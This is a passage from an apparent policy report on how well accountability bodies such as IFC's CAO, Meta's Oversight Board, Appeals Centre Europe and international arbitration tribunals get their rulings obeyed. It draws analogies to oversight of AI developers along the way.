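IFC answered that it could not be sued. A 1945 American law gives international organisations the "same immunity" from lawsuits as foreign governments. At the time, American courts hardly ever allowed suits against friendly foreign governments, but a 1976 statute allows suits over a government's commercial activities. The lower courts held that IFC kept the broader immunity of 1945. In February 2019 the Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to one, ruling in *Jam v. IFC* that the immunity of international organisations changes with that of foreign governments. IFC had warned that this would bring a flood of foreign plaintiffs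 into American courts.

The fishing families then lost on the narrower question of whether their suit was based on conduct with a close enough connection to the United States, as the exception for commercial activity requires. They pointed to decisions that IFC staff had made in Washington. In 2020 a district judge held that the suit was essentially about the failure to make sure that a plant in India was designed and run safely, and that this failure had happened in India. The appeals court agreed in 2021, and in April 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time.

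Eleven years after the complaint, the families had a finding in their favour and a Supreme Court victory, but no court had decided whether IFC owed them anything. The client had meanwhile repaid its loan, and IFC never fully addressed the harm, according to Accountability Counsel. Unlike CAO, the courts could have awarded damages and enforced them, but the case failed at admission, where most complaints to the mechanisms also fail. The Supreme Court's ruling still ended IFC's claim to complete immunity, so a future case with stronger American connections might get further.

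### IFC's framework for remedies

In April 2025 the Boards of IFC and MIGA approved the framework on remedies, the first of its kind at a development bank, for a three-year trial. IFC and MIGA undertake to use their influence over clients and may also fund "enabling activities", which are fact-finding, technical help, and community-wide development programmes. The client remains responsible for compensation. Any contribution from IFC is voluntary and is not an admission of liability. The framework allows for other kinds of payment, but management would have to propose them to the Board.

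IFC gives several reasons for not promising to pay compensation itself:

- Clients might do less to prevent or repair harm if they expected IFC to pay.
- Open-ended costs could weaken IFC's finances and make it avoid risky projects in the poorest countries.
- Payments could encourage lawsuits and weaken the principle that lenders and minority investors have limited liability.
- No other development bank has made such a promise, so IFC would be at a disadvantage.

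The concern about clients is reasonable, but lenders could address it by making clients pay instead of leaving victims unpaid. Anthony Cotton of the UN human rights office told the April forum that lenders could write a contingency fund into the contracts for high-risk projects. The money would then be available before any harm occurred, and the client would bear the cost. This wouldn't help people already harmed under older contracts. A common standard would address the worry about going first, as it would for AI developers.

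Results in the first year were modest. Emmanuel Boulet, the IFC manager in charge of responding to grievances, told the forum that the internal directive for applying the framework was still a draft. The Board was still discussing how to measure success, although the framework had promised indicators within six months. Nobody at the forum described IFC paying cash to a complainant.

The most substantial programme, which began before the framework, offers services to survivors of sexual abuse connected with Bridge International Academies, a chain of private schools in Kenya that IFC had backed. Boulet said it was the first time he had seen IFC run such a programme independently of a client. Bugalski credited IFC for it but said the complainants didn't feel they had received any remedy for the abuse.

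In Liberia, IFC was struggling to reach communities on a rubber plantation because its client had sold the business. CAO's head of compliance, Gabriela Stocks, said people there were owed several million dollars for trees cut down when the plantation expanded, and that a community programme would not make up that amount. IFC's Board had earlier held back CAO's report on a rubber company in Liberia for more than a year, according to ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026).

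IFC's attempt to help people living near coal plants in the Philippines failed. IFC had invested five times in RCBC, a bank that financed the plants, and at one point held 12% of its shares and a board seat. After CAO found fault with IFC's supervision, IFC paid for an independent study, which Bugalski estimated cost about $3 million. The study made some 186 recommendations, but the communities never saw it. Bugalski blamed a confidentiality agreement that IFC and RCBC had signed with the consultants, while Boulet blamed a different agreement, between the consultants and the complainants. In January 2025, CAO concluded that IFC had not shown it had effectively carried out its plan (Saldinger, 2025, *IFC response to problematic Philippine investment lacking, says watchdog*). IFC has since sold its stake, and Bugalski said the communities had received nothing.

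Boulet conceded that IFC loses much of its influence once it pays out the money, and that complainants often wait five years or more for an action plan. Bank Information Center's *Will IFC’s Remedy Framework and Responsible Exit Principles Deliver for Communities?* criticises the framework for excluding closed projects, which gives clients a reason to leave early. An AI reviewer would have a similar problem if a developer could end its contract with the reviewer during an investigation.

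### When the Board rejected the finding

Until this year, complainants who got a finding from CAO could at least expect the Board to accept it. In February 2022, borrowers in Cambodia complained that six lenders financed by IFC had made predatory loans and collected debts aggressively. IFC's management challenged CAO's decision to investigate, the first time it had used its 2021 power to do so, but later withdrew the objection. In October 2025, CAO reported that IFC had broken its environmental and social policies and that borrowers had suffered harm as a result. Management replied that those policies didn't apply to microfinance, which would put the case outside CAO's mandate.

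On 23 June 2026 the Board sided with management, stating that there had been "no policy noncompliance" (IFC 2026). It still approved a special plan for the 18 complainants. IFC is to hire a local facilitator to help them seek easier loan terms, and to support a financial ombudsman for Cambodia. CAO will monitor the plan. Some of the 18 may end up better off than complainants in other cases where the Board accepted the findings, so a finding isn't always necessary for a remedy.

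CAO's director general, Janine Ferretti, resigned two days later. In *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti* (2026), she wrote that she had decided to leave in the wake of the Board's decision, but she did not criticise it. ICIJ reported that the Board also barred CAO from taking new microfinance complaints and told it to suspend its existing ones, ten in Cambodia and one in Rwanda.

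Two weeks before the microfinance decision, the Boards approved merging CAO, the Inspection Panel and the World Bank's mediation service. The World Bank (2026) promised that the merger would not affect pending cases and that the new body's rules would be no weaker than the old ones. Those rules are still unwritten, according to Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026). The microfinance decision was separate from the merger, but it showed that the Board could remove a whole category of cases while CAO was working on them.

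In TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026), two of Accountability Counsel's staff see a pattern, pointing out that the Board also removed access to CAO for people near a hydropower project in Bhutan. Findings still lead to plans in other cases. IFC describes a Board-approved plan for the Karot hydropower project, where CAO had found that IFC failed to get labour problems resolved in time.

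The Cambodian case also shows that a power to order would not have been enough alone. If CAO's orders had been binding but the Board could still decide which policies covered microfinance, the Board could have cancelled an order by ruling that no policy applied. A panel for an AI developer would need final authority to interpret the developer's rules, or at least a neutral court to resolve disputes about what they mean.

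### How to test whether orders would help

Accountability Counsel wants new grievance mechanisms that can bind their banks. The existing record can't show how well they would work, because it contains no set of similar complaints handled by panels with and without the power to give orders.

The European Investment Bank comes closest to making its grievance mechanism's recommendations binding. Under a tacit understanding, management must carry them out unless it objects. The bank rarely publishes how management responded. If the bank did, researchers could compare its record with those of banks where a recommendation has no effect until management adopts it. They would need to compare similar recommendations, since easy ones are likely to be carried out under either rule.

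A randomized trial would give stronger evidence. A bank could let its panel order compensation of up to $5 million per case in randomly chosen countries and keep the advisory system in the others. An independent assessor would estimate what each group of complainants had lost and, some years later, how much it had recovered. The researchers would have to count every complaint filed, including those not admitted, because a bank that faces binding orders has more reason to contest whether complaints are admitted.

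Suppose 100 groups complain under each system, advisory and binding, and each group has lost $1 million. The advisory panel admits 25 complaints, and those groups recover 20% of their losses, or $5 million in total. Under the binding system, groups whose complaints are admitted recover 50%. If the panel admits 15, they recover $7.5 million. If the bank's lawyers keep the number down to eight, they recover only $4 million, and complainants as a group are worse off than under the advisory system, even though the bank complied with more of the panel's decisions.

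The trial should measure more than money. At the April forum, Megan Pearson of Accountability Counsel proposed asking whether the harm had stopped, whether communities had received something they recognised as a remedy, whether the remedy had lasted, and whether the bank and its clients had changed their behaviour. The trial should also track lending. If IFC is right that liability would deter it from risky projects, its investment would fall in the countries with binding panels, and people there might lose jobs or electricity they wanted.

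## Whether a company obeys a review body it created: Meta's Oversight Board

Unlike the development banks' grievance panels, Meta's Oversight Board can give orders, which the company promised in advance to obey. Mark Zuckerberg first suggested the idea in April 2018 as something "almost like a Supreme Court" for Facebook, according to Lawfare, and the Board chose its first cases in October 2020. By the Board's account, Meta has obeyed every order since. But most of those orders concerned a handful of posts and required very little of Meta.

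### What Meta agreed to

A user who disagrees with Meta's decision to remove their post, or to leave up a post they reported, must first exhaust Meta's own appeals. The user then has 15 days to appeal to the Board, which picks the cases it thinks will best guide future decisions. Meta can also refer cases. A panel of five members decides each case, and the other members review the draft decision.

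Under the current charter of the Oversight Board (2023), Meta must carry out the Board's decision in a case promptly unless doing so could break the law. The bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) give Meta seven days. The Board can order Meta to restore a post, remove it or put it behind a warning screen. It can't order Meta to pay anyone or change a rule, but it can recommend a new rule, and Meta then has 60 days to respond publicly.

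A good deal lies outside the Board's reach:

- private messages, and everything on WhatsApp and Messenger
- Marketplace listings, fundraisers, Facebook Dating and spam
- decisions about intellectual property, or that Meta made because the law required them
- illegal posts, if allowing them could lead a government to act against Meta.

Meta decides whether a case falls under one of the legal exemptions, though it must give the Oversight Board its reasons. IFC's Board had a similar power when it ruled that no policy covered microfinance. Meta can also withhold information that it considers unnecessary or legally sensitive. While a case is pending, Meta decides what happens to the post, so the Oversight Board cannot order interim measures.

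Meta applies a ruling on one post to identical posts in a similar context only if it finds that it has the technical and operational capacity to do so. This condition matters because one video can have thousands of copies on a platform.

### If Meta refused

Meta used a charter, a trust and a contract, three of the legal instruments that a developer might use to bind itself. Only the contract offers an obvious way to take Meta to court. The trustees created a company, Oversight Board LLC, which pays the members and sells the Board's services to Meta. If the services contract obliges Meta to obey rulings, the LLC could presumably sue for breach. But the LLC's managers are the Board's co-chairs and the trustees, whom Meta appoints, and they would be suing their only source of funding.

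The charter gives users no right to enforce a ruling, names no court or arbitrator, and sets no penalty. If Meta ignored an order to restore a user's photograph, the user could complain to journalists or a consumer-protection agency, and the Board could publish a statement criticizing Meta.

### Half a million appeals, 65 decisions

People sent the Board 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than the year before, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The Board issued 65 decisions, or one for about every 8,600 appeals. The number is low partly because the Board looks for cases with wide consequences.

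Meta had already changed its mind in 31 of those 65 decisions. When the Oversight Board selects a case, Meta reviews the post again, and if it admits a mistake, the Board can issue a short "summary decision". The Board counts these decisions as binding, even though Meta has already conceded. In the other 34 decisions, Meta and the Board could still disagree, but the Board sided with Meta in some of them.

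Meta has quickly carried out the orders it has received. *Responding to the Oversight Board's First Decisions* (Bickert, 2021) announced that Facebook had restored posts in three cases on the day the Board published its first rulings, in January 2021. The Board was still issuing orders in September 2026, when it told Facebook to remove deepfakes of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner and added nine recommendations, according to *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026).

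The claim of perfect compliance in the Oversight Board's five-year report is quite credible. Anyone who knows where a post was can check whether it is still there, and a user who had won a case would have good reason to complain if Meta ignored the ruling. Compliance is harder to check for copies of a post, because the Board's annual report has no figures on how many Meta found after each ruling or how many it left alone.

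### How 75% becomes 19%

The five-year report also states that Meta has "implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. The annual report, published a few months earlier, has a similar figure of 74% but a looser definition, which includes recommendations still in progress and those that Meta describes as work it already does. It also breaks the total down by status, as of 18 August 2025:

| Status | Recommendations | Share of 317 | Running total |
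|---|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented, with published evidence | 60 | 19% | 19% |
| Partly implemented, with published evidence | 47 | 15% | 34% |
| Meta says it has done this or already does it, without published proof | 47 | 15% | 49% |
| Progress reported | 89 | 28% | 77% |
| Declined | 46 | 15% | |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 | 8% | |

(The rows add up to 315, not 317, and the first four come to 77%, not 74%. The Board does not explain either difference.)

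Meta had fully and demonstrably carried out about one recommendation in five. Counting every unfinished recommendation against Meta is harsh, because some need years of engineering. Excluding the 89 in progress, Meta had fully implemented 26% and at least partially implemented 47%. Since the previous annual report, full implementations had risen by 15 and partial ones by 17.

Meta uses yet another count. It had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Meta says in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it has committed to implementing 80% of them "or exploring the feasibility" of doing so. The 80% can therefore include recommendations that Meta is still considering, however long that takes.

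In the appendix to its report for the second half of 2025, Meta gives updates on 89 recommendations (not the same 89 as in the table above). It lists 21 as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long-term and two as needing no further updates. "Complete" often means only that Meta has finished with the matter. For example, the Board asked Meta to make sure that a new research tool, the Meta Content Library, was as good as the one it replaced, to be tested by a survey in which at least 75% of researchers said they could reasonably carry on their work. Meta pointed to its log of product updates instead, reported no survey result, and marked the recommendation complete. It also labelled the recommendation "implementing in part", which indicates that it had not done everything the Board asked.

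In a related recommendation, the Board asked for evidence that Meta had given most users of the old tool access to the new one within three weeks. Meta cited a new application portal, refused on privacy grounds to share a list of the old tool's users, and marked the recommendation complete as well.

Neither side's percentage measures how much a recommendation mattered. One of the 317 led Meta to let users avoid a penalty for a first minor offence by completing a short lesson. Nearly 3 million people started the lesson within three months of its launch in early 2025, and more than 80% finished. Another led Meta to relax its rules on the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", which had caused more removals than any other word. The Board's staff found that, after the change, the daily number of posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. News events might explain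 some of that increase, because the staff only compared posts from before and after the change. Still, either change affected far more people than an order about one photograph.

### Trump's suspension: the Board sets a deadline

Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely on 7 January 2021, the day after his supporters attacked the US Capitol, and then asked the Board to review the suspension. The Board asked Facebook 46 questions, and Facebook declined to answer seven. On 5 May the Board ruled that Facebook had been right to suspend him but that its rules did not include indefinite suspension as a penalty.

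Facebook had to choose a proper penalty for Trump within six months. A month later, it announced a two-year suspension under a new scale of penalties for public figures that it had written for the purpose. The Oversight Board acknowledged that Facebook had met the deadline and welcomed its adoption of many of the accompanying recommendations. Trump got his accounts back in early 2023.

The ruling meant Facebook could no longer put off the decision until the politics were easier, but Facebook still chose the penalty and wrote the rule that justified it. An order to reinstate Trump within seven days, or to ban him for life, would have been a much harder test of whether the company would obey. The ruling was less expensive for the company than Trump's lawsuit over the suspension, which Meta paid $25 million to settle in January 2025.

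### Hun Sen: the expensive part was advice

In January 2023 Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his political opponents with violence in a video on Facebook. Meta left it up as newsworthy. The Board overturned that decision in June, less than a month before a national election, and Meta had to take the video down. The Board also recommended that Meta suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months.

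Meta removed the video but announced in August that it would not suspend Cambodia's leader, saying that a suspension would not fit its normal enforcement policies. Cambodia's government had by then barred the Board's members from the country, which suggests it might also have retaliated against Meta for suspending him. The Board's binding order only required Meta to remove one video, which Cambodians had already been able to watch for months. Meta was free to reject the recommended suspension, which could have lost it the Cambodian market.

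Facebook had accepted a binding ruling on Trump's suspension two years earlier. In that case it had asked the Board to rule on his account, whereas the Cambodian case concerned a post.

### January 2025: Meta changes the rules

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on Community Notes, in which users add context to one another's posts. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful conduct and reduced its automatic searches for less serious violations. Meta didn't need the Board's permission for any of these changes, which affected more posts than all the Board's rulings together.

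The Board responded in April with a set of rulings on individual posts. It criticised Meta for acting hastily and for publishing no assessment of the effect on human rights. It also recommended that Meta keep comparing Community Notes with fact-checking for speed, accuracy and volume, and publish the results. At the end of 2025, Meta was still "assessing feasibility".

In November 2025 the Board accepted Meta's request for advice on extending Community Notes beyond the United States. The advice may well influence where Meta introduces them, but Meta asked for it ten months after the most important decision, the changes of January 2025. So far, Meta's only obligation to the Board over those changes has been to reply in writing.

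### Account bans: Meta picks the test case

Losing an account can mean losing a business or years of photographs, and users have complained to Board members about it since the beginning. They can't appeal a ban to the Board. The bylaws also require anyone who files an appeal to have an active Facebook or Instagram account, so a person banned from both can't file any appeal.

The Oversight Board ruled on a permanent account ban for the first time on 4 June 2026, in a pilot that Meta had agreed to. Meta chose the case. It had banned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with the ban in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026).

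They also found several problems with how Meta bans people. Meta had acted on the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. One Meta web page said a 30-day block on posting could follow five violations, while another said ten. Instagram had no penalty between a block on live broadcasts and a permanent ban. More than 750 people sent usable comments, and many said they had never learned why Meta had banned them or could not get anyone to review an appeal.

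None of this obliged Meta to act. Meta had won the case, so it had no order to carry out, and the Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. The Board instead set out principles for the whole industry, which Meta doesn't have to respond to. The Board expects to make recommendations in later cases. It announced another case on 2 December, according to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). Meta referred that one too. It concerns an account with a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascists in its profile picture, and the user never appealed against the ban.

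A more contentious dispute arose in October, when Meta removed content linked to the American protest movement No Kings and to Brazil's election. Meta blamed technical glitches, while critics alleged suppression (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*). The co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) responded with a non-binding public statement.

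### One customer

Meta can't punish the Board for a ruling by emptying its trust, but it can decline to add more money. Under the bylaws, the trustees have to request future funding, and Meta uses the trust's annual reports to decide on it.

Meta added $30 million in 2024, enough to fund the Board through 2027, and the Board made some budget cuts of its own. In 2026 Meta agreed to pay for one more year, through 2028. The announcement by Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, does not give the amount. It mentions Meta's renewed commitment to refer cases, answer questions, ask for advice and respond to recommendations. (The promise to obey rulings is in the charter, and so didn't need renewing.)

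A Board that wanted funding for 2029 would have reason to hesitate before demanding something Meta would strongly oppose, much like an auditor hoping to have its contract renewed. No direct evidence shows that this has softened a ruling, and the Board often criticises Meta.

The Board would depend less on Meta if it had other customers. It still hoped to work for other companies, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* (2025). But Meta can block this, because the bylaws allow the Board to review content on other services only if Meta agrees, and nobody can amend the charter without Meta's consent.

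### Europe's non-binding alternative

Since 2024, people in the European Union have also been able to take disputes with online platforms to independent bodies, which governments certify under the EU's Digital Services Act. Platforms must deal with these bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust and covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest.

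It handles far more cases than the Board. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, when it received over 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible. It made 10,285 decisions, in 65 days on average:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Reviewed the content and upheld the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
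| Decided for the user by default, because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |

The Centre usually did not see the disputed content, but when it did, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. People sent it more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, and platforms supplied enough material for it to decide fewer than 150. Some platforms said they couldn't find the post in question.

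The default rule in the user's favour doesn't penalise the platform for staying silent, as such a rule should, because the platform can ignore the default decision too. The Centre says that frustrated users write to it every week after "winning" in this way.

How often platforms follow the decisions is unknown because the Centre doesn't get consistent data from them. It does report individual successes, such as Meta restoring a Czech photographer's picture. If platforms obeyed every decision based on a review of the content and ignored every default, users would have got what they asked for in 1,714 of the 9,092 decisions in their favour, or 19%. The real figure could be much higher or lower. A platform that obeyed only the decisions based on a review could leave out the defaults and report 100% compliance.

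The Oversight Board does better on both counts. Meta generally supplies the post, answers questions, and publicly reports what it did about each ruling. This may be partly because the rulings are binding, but it may also be because there are so few cases. Meta can give 65 cases a year close attention, and might be much less cooperative if the Board decided 10,000.

### Looking for an expensive ruling

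Meta has complied with every order from the Board, but nearly all of them have been easy to obey, so its record is weak evidence of whether it would obey a burdensome one. The existing rulings could still provide some evidence, because they are harder to carry out fully when a post has more copies. After each order to remove a post, researchers could search the Meta Content Library for identical posts, once when the seven days are up and again two months later. If Meta removed 95% of the copies when there were 50 but only 20% when there were 50,000, that would suggest that it obeys less as the burden grows, even though it had complied with every order about the original post. The researchers would have to allow for copies that are harmless in context, such as news reports, and for real technical limits.

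A better test needs a ruling that Meta has a strong reason to avoid. Meta could let users appeal against account bans, which would require a change to the bylaws on who may bring a case. It already has the power to propose that change. Sooner or later the Board would order Meta to restore an account that a government or a large advertiser wanted removed. Before each ruling, Meta could give an outside auditor an estimate of what losing would cost, so that nobody could decide afterwards which cases had been costly.

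Obeying a few such rulings would not show that Meta reliably obeys them. A company that tended to refuse one expensive order in four would still have about a 24% chance of obeying five in a row, and a 6% chance of obeying ten. A single refusal would be more informative, if people recognised it. But Meta could avoid complying without openly defying an order, by finding a legal exemption, deciding that the case was ineligible, or letting the Board's funding run out the following year. Researchers would need to record these responses as well as the rulings Meta obeyed.

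## Whether legally binding awards are obeyed: international arbitration

International arbitration is a harder test of obedience than the Oversight Board, whose orders are mostly inexpensive to follow. Arbitrators regularly order companies and governments to pay millions of dollars, and courts in most countries will seize a loser's property if it doesn't pay. Most losers seem to pay in the end, though less reliably than arbitration lawyers often say, and Spain has refused for years to pay awards it could easily afford.

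### How a private ruling becomes a court order

Arbitrators are private individuals, usually lawyers, whom the two sides choose and pay. They have no power over anyone who hasn't agreed to arbitrate. Companies usually agree in a contract clause, before any dispute arises. Governments often agree in an investment treaty, which lets investors from the other country bring claims against them without a contract.

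Suppose the developer whose AI agent broke into Maria's server had agreed to arbitrate such claims, and an arbitrator awarded her the $40,000 she spent investigating. If the developer didn't pay, Maria could ask a court to recognise the award, which would give it much the same force as a judgment. The developer could oppose her only on narrow grounds, for example that the arbitrator took a bribe, refused to hear its side or decided a question that the agreement didn't cover. Showing that the arbitrator had misread the test logs would not normally help. Once the court recognised the award, Maria could have the money taken from the developer's bank account.

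If Maria's firm were in Ireland and the arbitration took place in Dublin, she could still do this in California. The New York Convention, a 1958 treaty with more than 170 member countries, requires courts to enforce awards made abroad. It lists the reasons a court may refuse, including an invalid agreement to arbitrate and a conflict with the public policy of the court's country.

Disputes between foreign investors and governments often go instead to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a part of the World Bank Group that has its own treaty. Under that treaty, national courts can't review an award, even on grounds of public policy. They check that the copy is genuine and then treat the award as a final judgment of their own country's courts. A party that objects has to ask a new ICSID committee to annul the award, on grounds such as corruption or that the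 tribunal clearly exceeded its powers. Committees had annulled 5% of awards by the end of 2023, according to ICSID.

ICSID awards are unusually hard to challenge, but they can be hard to collect because the debtor is often a government. The treaty leaves each country's laws on state immunity in place. These laws generally protect embassies, warships and other property that a foreign state uses for public purposes, so the winner has to find commercial property to seize.

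US federal courts rarely side with the party that lost an international arbitration. Wolters Kluwer's *Do National Courts Really Give Effect to 90% of All International Arbitral Awards?* covers 960 petitions to enforce or overturn international awards, filed in those courts between 2011 and 2019. It draws on the courts' own dockets because commercial legal databases leave out many routine cases. The loser did not contest the outcome in 59% of all petitions. Judges accepted a substantive challenge to the award in 5.7% of the petitions that the loser did contest. The winner was turned away in 14.6% of contested petitions when procedural failures are included, such as suing in a court that had no jurisdiction over the loser.

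### ICSID's 66% and 90%

The fullest count of what happens after ICSID's awards is by its own staff (ICSID, 2024). It covers awards made by the end of 2021, which gave losers at least two years to pay, and leaves out annulled awards and those still under challenge. The treaty gives ICSID no means of monitoring payment, so staff searched public records and asked the winners or their lawyers. They learned what had happened to 231 of 253 awards. Of those 231, 151 granted damages and 80 granted only legal costs.

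The counts marked "about" follow from percentages in the study.

| | Damages awards | Costs-only awards |
|---|---|---|
| Loser paid voluntarily or settled | about 100 | about 29 |
| Winner collected through enforcement | 8 | 5 |
| Enforcement failed | 3 | 7 |
| Enforcement pending or result unknown | about 36 | about 15 |
| Winner did not try to enforce | about 4 | about 24 |
| **Total** | **151** | **80** |
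| Voluntary payment or settlement, share of all | 66% | 36% |
| Voluntary payment or settlement, share of known outcomes | 90% | 71% |

Losers voluntarily paid or settled about 100 of the 151 damages awards, or 66%. Leaving out the 40 awards in the fourth and fifth rows raises the share to 90% (100 of the remaining 111). ICSID also reports that winners were satisfied in 97% of cases with a known outcome, which includes the eight that collected through enforcement. Measured against all 151 awards, the share of satisfied winners is 72%.

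Leaving out the unknown cases is reasonable only if they will turn out much like the known ones. They probably won't, because a government that pays within a month has a known outcome straight away, while one that fights in five countries stays in the "pending" row for years. Fifteen of the pending cases were between an EU country and an investor from another EU country, a group that includes many of Spain's cases. If all 15 winners got nothing and the other unknown cases were still left out, the 97% would fall to 86%. But some of the losers in pending cases will pay, so 66% is probably too low.

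ICSID also defines "voluntary" generously. The definition includes losers who paid only after the winner went to court, and settlements for less than the full amount, provided the winner was content. An investor owed $100 million who gave up after four years and accepted $30 million would count the same as one who got the full sum the next day.

Winners of costs-only awards did much worse, and about 24 of the 80 never tried to enforce them. More than a third of these awards were for less than $1 million, and hiring lawyers abroad to collect such a sum can cost more than it brings in. Some of the debtors may also have had nothing to seize. Maria's $40,000 would be smaller than almost any of these awards, so a right to enforce it would be worth little to her unless the developer also had to pay her collection costs.

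### The 90% that lawyers quote

*Complying in the Shadow of the Award* (Rogers, Drahozal and colleagues, 2025) examined how often the losing side obeys an award in arbitration between companies, using court records and awards from the International Chamber of Commerce, a leading arbitration institution. It found that at most 74.2% of awards were obeyed voluntarily in arbitrations based in the United States. Lawyers often say that losers carry out 90% of awards without any court getting involved, and give this as a reason to choose arbitration. Rogers and her colleagues describe that claim as "armchair empiricism". Earlier attempts to check it had relied on surveys that asked people to estimate the rate.

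The figure is presumably a maximum, because some losers never paid and were never sued. But it doesn't follow that a quarter of losers refused to pay. A winner has three years to get an international award confirmed in an American federal court, and the resulting judgment can last five to ten years, so some winners file as a precaution. Rogers and colleagues also found that losers frequently paid after the winner went to court but before the court forced them to. It is debatable whether those payments were voluntary, since the losers may have paid only because they expected the judge to make them.

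Respondents to the *International Arbitration Survey* (2025), by the law firm White & Case and Queen Mary University of London, still held the traditional view that losers generally comply with awards. They said that private parties comply more than governments do. That difference is plausible, since companies can't claim immunity, but the survey records lawyers' impressions rather than a count of payments.

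### What outsiders can find out

A second count of awards against governments relied entirely on public information. Strain, Lie and colleagues (2024), in *Compliance politics and international investment disputes*, began with 1,271 known treaty disputes up to the end of 2020 and identified 260 in which the state had broken its obligations. Sixteen researchers then searched court records, company statements and the press for evidence of what happened next. Other researchers repeated the work on a tenth of the cases without seeing the original answers, and their answers largely matched.

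Of 236 awards that ordered compensation, researchers found evidence of full or partial payment in 101, or 43%. Committees or courts had annulled 17, and states had clearly refused to pay ten. For the remaining 108, public sources did not show whether the state had paid.

This looks far worse than ICSID's result, mostly because of the unknown cases. If the annulled and unknown awards are left out, as ICSID did, 111 remain, and states paid at least part of 101 of them, or 91%. (ICSID's denominator was also 111, by coincidence.) If the unknown cases are kept in, states are known to have paid at least part of 46% of the 219 awards that remained in force, and the true figure could be as high as 95%. ICSID could narrow the range by asking winners whether they had been paid. Unlike ICSID's data, the public dataset also includes awards from other institutions, for which the researchers found fewer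 payments.

Disputes can also end without payment. A tribunal ordered Egypt to pay the Spanish company Unión Fenosa $2 billion after gas supplies to its plant stopped. The two sides instead agreed to restart the plant and rearrange its ownership, and Egypt paid the company nothing directly. Pakistan settled an award of $845 million partly by releasing detained ships. Payments, settlements and annulments together had ended 61% of the disputes. However, Venezuela counts as having paid in one case because it paid a mining company over $250 million, although it still owed $930 million.

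Payment rates also differed greatly between countries, which averages don't show. Argentina had paid at least something on 83% of its awards, Venezuela on 12% and Spain on 5%. Larger awards were more likely to go unpaid, and among those of more than $1 billion, about as many went unpaid as were paid. This may be because large awards fell on countries that were less willing or able to pay, but the pattern is another reason for caution about Meta's record.

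### Spain can pay and hasn't

From about 2010, Spain cut subsidies it had promised to solar and wind farms. Foreign investors went to arbitration and won repeatedly. Economía Digital's *España pierde en Singapur la batalla por los 291 millones* (2026) reports that, by the companies' count, Spain had yet to pay 27 awards worth about €1.75 billion as of October 2026. Spain could clearly afford this sum, which is roughly 0.1% of its annual output.

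Spain does have a legal argument for not paying. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2021 that EU law doesn't allow investors from one member country to take another member country to arbitration under the energy treaty that most of these claims relied on. The European Commission also regards paying the awards as state aid that needs its approval, and in 2025 it told Spain not to pay one of them. Spain therefore faces two contradictory binding instructions. An AI developer could face a similar conflict if a panel ordered it to hand over test logs that a privacy law required it to keep secret.

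Courts outside the EU have mostly not accepted the argument. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court refused to hear Spain's case, which made final an appeals court ruling in the investors' favour (Bolsamania's *EEUU rechaza el recurso de España y despeja el camino* (2026)). Spain decided to keep fighting in the lower courts with points that the Trump administration had raised (Law360's *Spain To Seek 2nd Chance In Award Enforcement Cases*). By early October it had lost 13 cases there, the last four of which added more than €98 million to what it owed (El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026)). Later that month it lost in Singapore over a €291 million award to the energy company NextEra. The court added about €55,000 in costs, a small sum for the extra time Spain gained (El Español's *Singapur rechaza recurso de España y confirma indemnización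 de 291 millones* (2026)).

Seizures may be getting closer. In September El Español's *EEUU embarga a España* (2026) reported American backing for freezing Spanish assets, and in October the newspaper reported that the United States might allow investors to take €135 million. The September article put the whole debt at €2.3 billion, while Economía Digital's *España suma cuatro nuevas condenas en EEUU* (2026) put the amount already enforceable at €935 million. Interest, and which courts have confirmed which awards, may explain much of the gap.

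Publicity hasn't been enough to make Spain pay the arbitration awards against it. Wolters Kluwer's *Spain Tops the Ranking as the Most Non-Compliant State* reports that Spain headed a 2024 ranking of countries that ignore awards. *Vergüenza internacional* (Sánchez de la Cruz, 2026) still placed it ahead of Venezuela and Russia. Paying would mean giving public money to foreign investment funds against the European Commission's instructions, and ministers may well find that more embarrassing than the ranking.

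An AI developer would find it harder than a state to avoid paying an award. It has no sovereign immunity, keeps its money in ordinary banks, and collects subscriptions from customers within a court's jurisdiction. A developer that owed €291 million under a confirmed award could delay payment with appeals, but it couldn't protect its bank accounts from seizure by claiming they were public property.

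### When the loser has no money

American stockbrokers who don't pay arbitration awards can be suspended from the industry, a penalty most losers in arbitration don't face. FINRA, which regulates them, also runs the arbitration panels that hear their customers' complaints. A brokerage that loses has 30 days to pay, and FINRA can suspend it if it misses the deadline without a good reason, such as a pending court challenge. Being unable to pay is not an excuse when the winner is a customer.

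Even so, many customers have gone unpaid. The US General Accounting Office estimated in 2000 that brokers had failed to pay 80% of the $161 million that investors won in 1998, before FINRA took that name. Most of those brokers had gone out of business, and the threat of suspension is strong only against firms that want to keep trading. The Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association, whose lawyers represent customers, later found that $62 million of the money awarded in 2013, about a quarter, was unpaid.

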